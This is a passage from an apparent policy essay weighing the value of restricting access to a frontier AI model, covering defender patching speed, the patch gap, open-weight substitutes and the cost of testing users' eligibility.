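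In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 148 days after that release. For attacks of the kind AISI tested, the restriction could keep that level of ability from determined foreign users for about five months at most.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Five months can be worth a great deal if defenders use them. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that only defenders have it at first. The table shows how many flaws remain when an equally capable open model appears, depending on how fast the defenders fix them. (The figures are invented.)

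| Delay before the open model appears | Defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws a month | Defenders fix 3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 640 left | 941 left |
| 5 months | 328 left | 859 left |
| 10 months | 107 left | 737 left |

Fast defenders remove two-thirds of the flaws in five months. Slow defenders would still have most of them after ten months, so they would gain more from working faster than from doubling the delay. Also, if the eligibility test wrongly excludes the people who maintain a widely used program, its flaws will still be there when attackers get the open model.

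Defenders also have to get their repairs to users in time. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before the updated version reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Even if a defender finds a flaw months earlier, that does little to protect users from such attacks until they receive the update.

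Defenders were already under strain by October, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expected the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If so, defenders would benefit from more time than they are likely to have.

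Developers of open models can delay release themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Governments could try to impose longer delays, but Washington debated a ban on open models this summer and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and it would take useful tools from people who never misused them. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at.

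Delay helps much less when nobody can use the time to reduce the danger. A teenager refused a companion app may find one built on an open model within minutes, and withholding the licensed app for another five months would not make that teenager less vulnerable. Refusal may still help teenagers who don't look for a substitute, but those who use one go without any protections the licensed app had.

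### When restriction only moves users elsewhere

The earlier calculation included only the extra harm a malicious user would do with the licensed model, compared with what they would do if refused. That extra harm shrinks as substitutes improve. Suppose a malicious user would do $10 million of harm with the licensed model. If they would do only $4 million with the best open model, refusal would prevent $6 million of harm, more than the roughly $737,000 needed to justify testing in the earlier example. If they would do $9.5 million with the open model, refusal would prevent only $500,000, and the test would no longer be worth its cost.

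A good substitute also reduces the harm of wrongful refusals, because an honest researcher who fails the test can use Kimi K3.1 Pro too. But the company still has to test everyone, at $50 per test in the example. Even if honest users lost nothing by being refused, testing would be worthwhile only if a malicious user's extra harm exceeded about $526,000. If the extra harm were $500,000, testing would cost more than it saved.

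The company would also be unable to monitor the people it turned away. On a hosted model, it can notice a suspicious request, close the account and keep records for the police. It can do none of this when someone runs a private copy, so refusing a user who has an equally good substitute could make an attack harder to stop. This is an argument for admitting such users to a monitored service with strong filters, but only if the filters would catch them more often than refusal would stop them.

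A regulator could therefore retest the best open models every few months on the tasks that justified the restriction. A general ranking would be a poor guide, because an open model may be half a year behind overall and still be good enough for a particular attack. While open models fail those tasks, the restriction gives defenders useful time, provided they are still fixing flaws quickly. Once an open model succeeds, the regulator would have little reason to keep testing users before giving them access to that capability, even if it still restricted newer and more dangerous capabilities.
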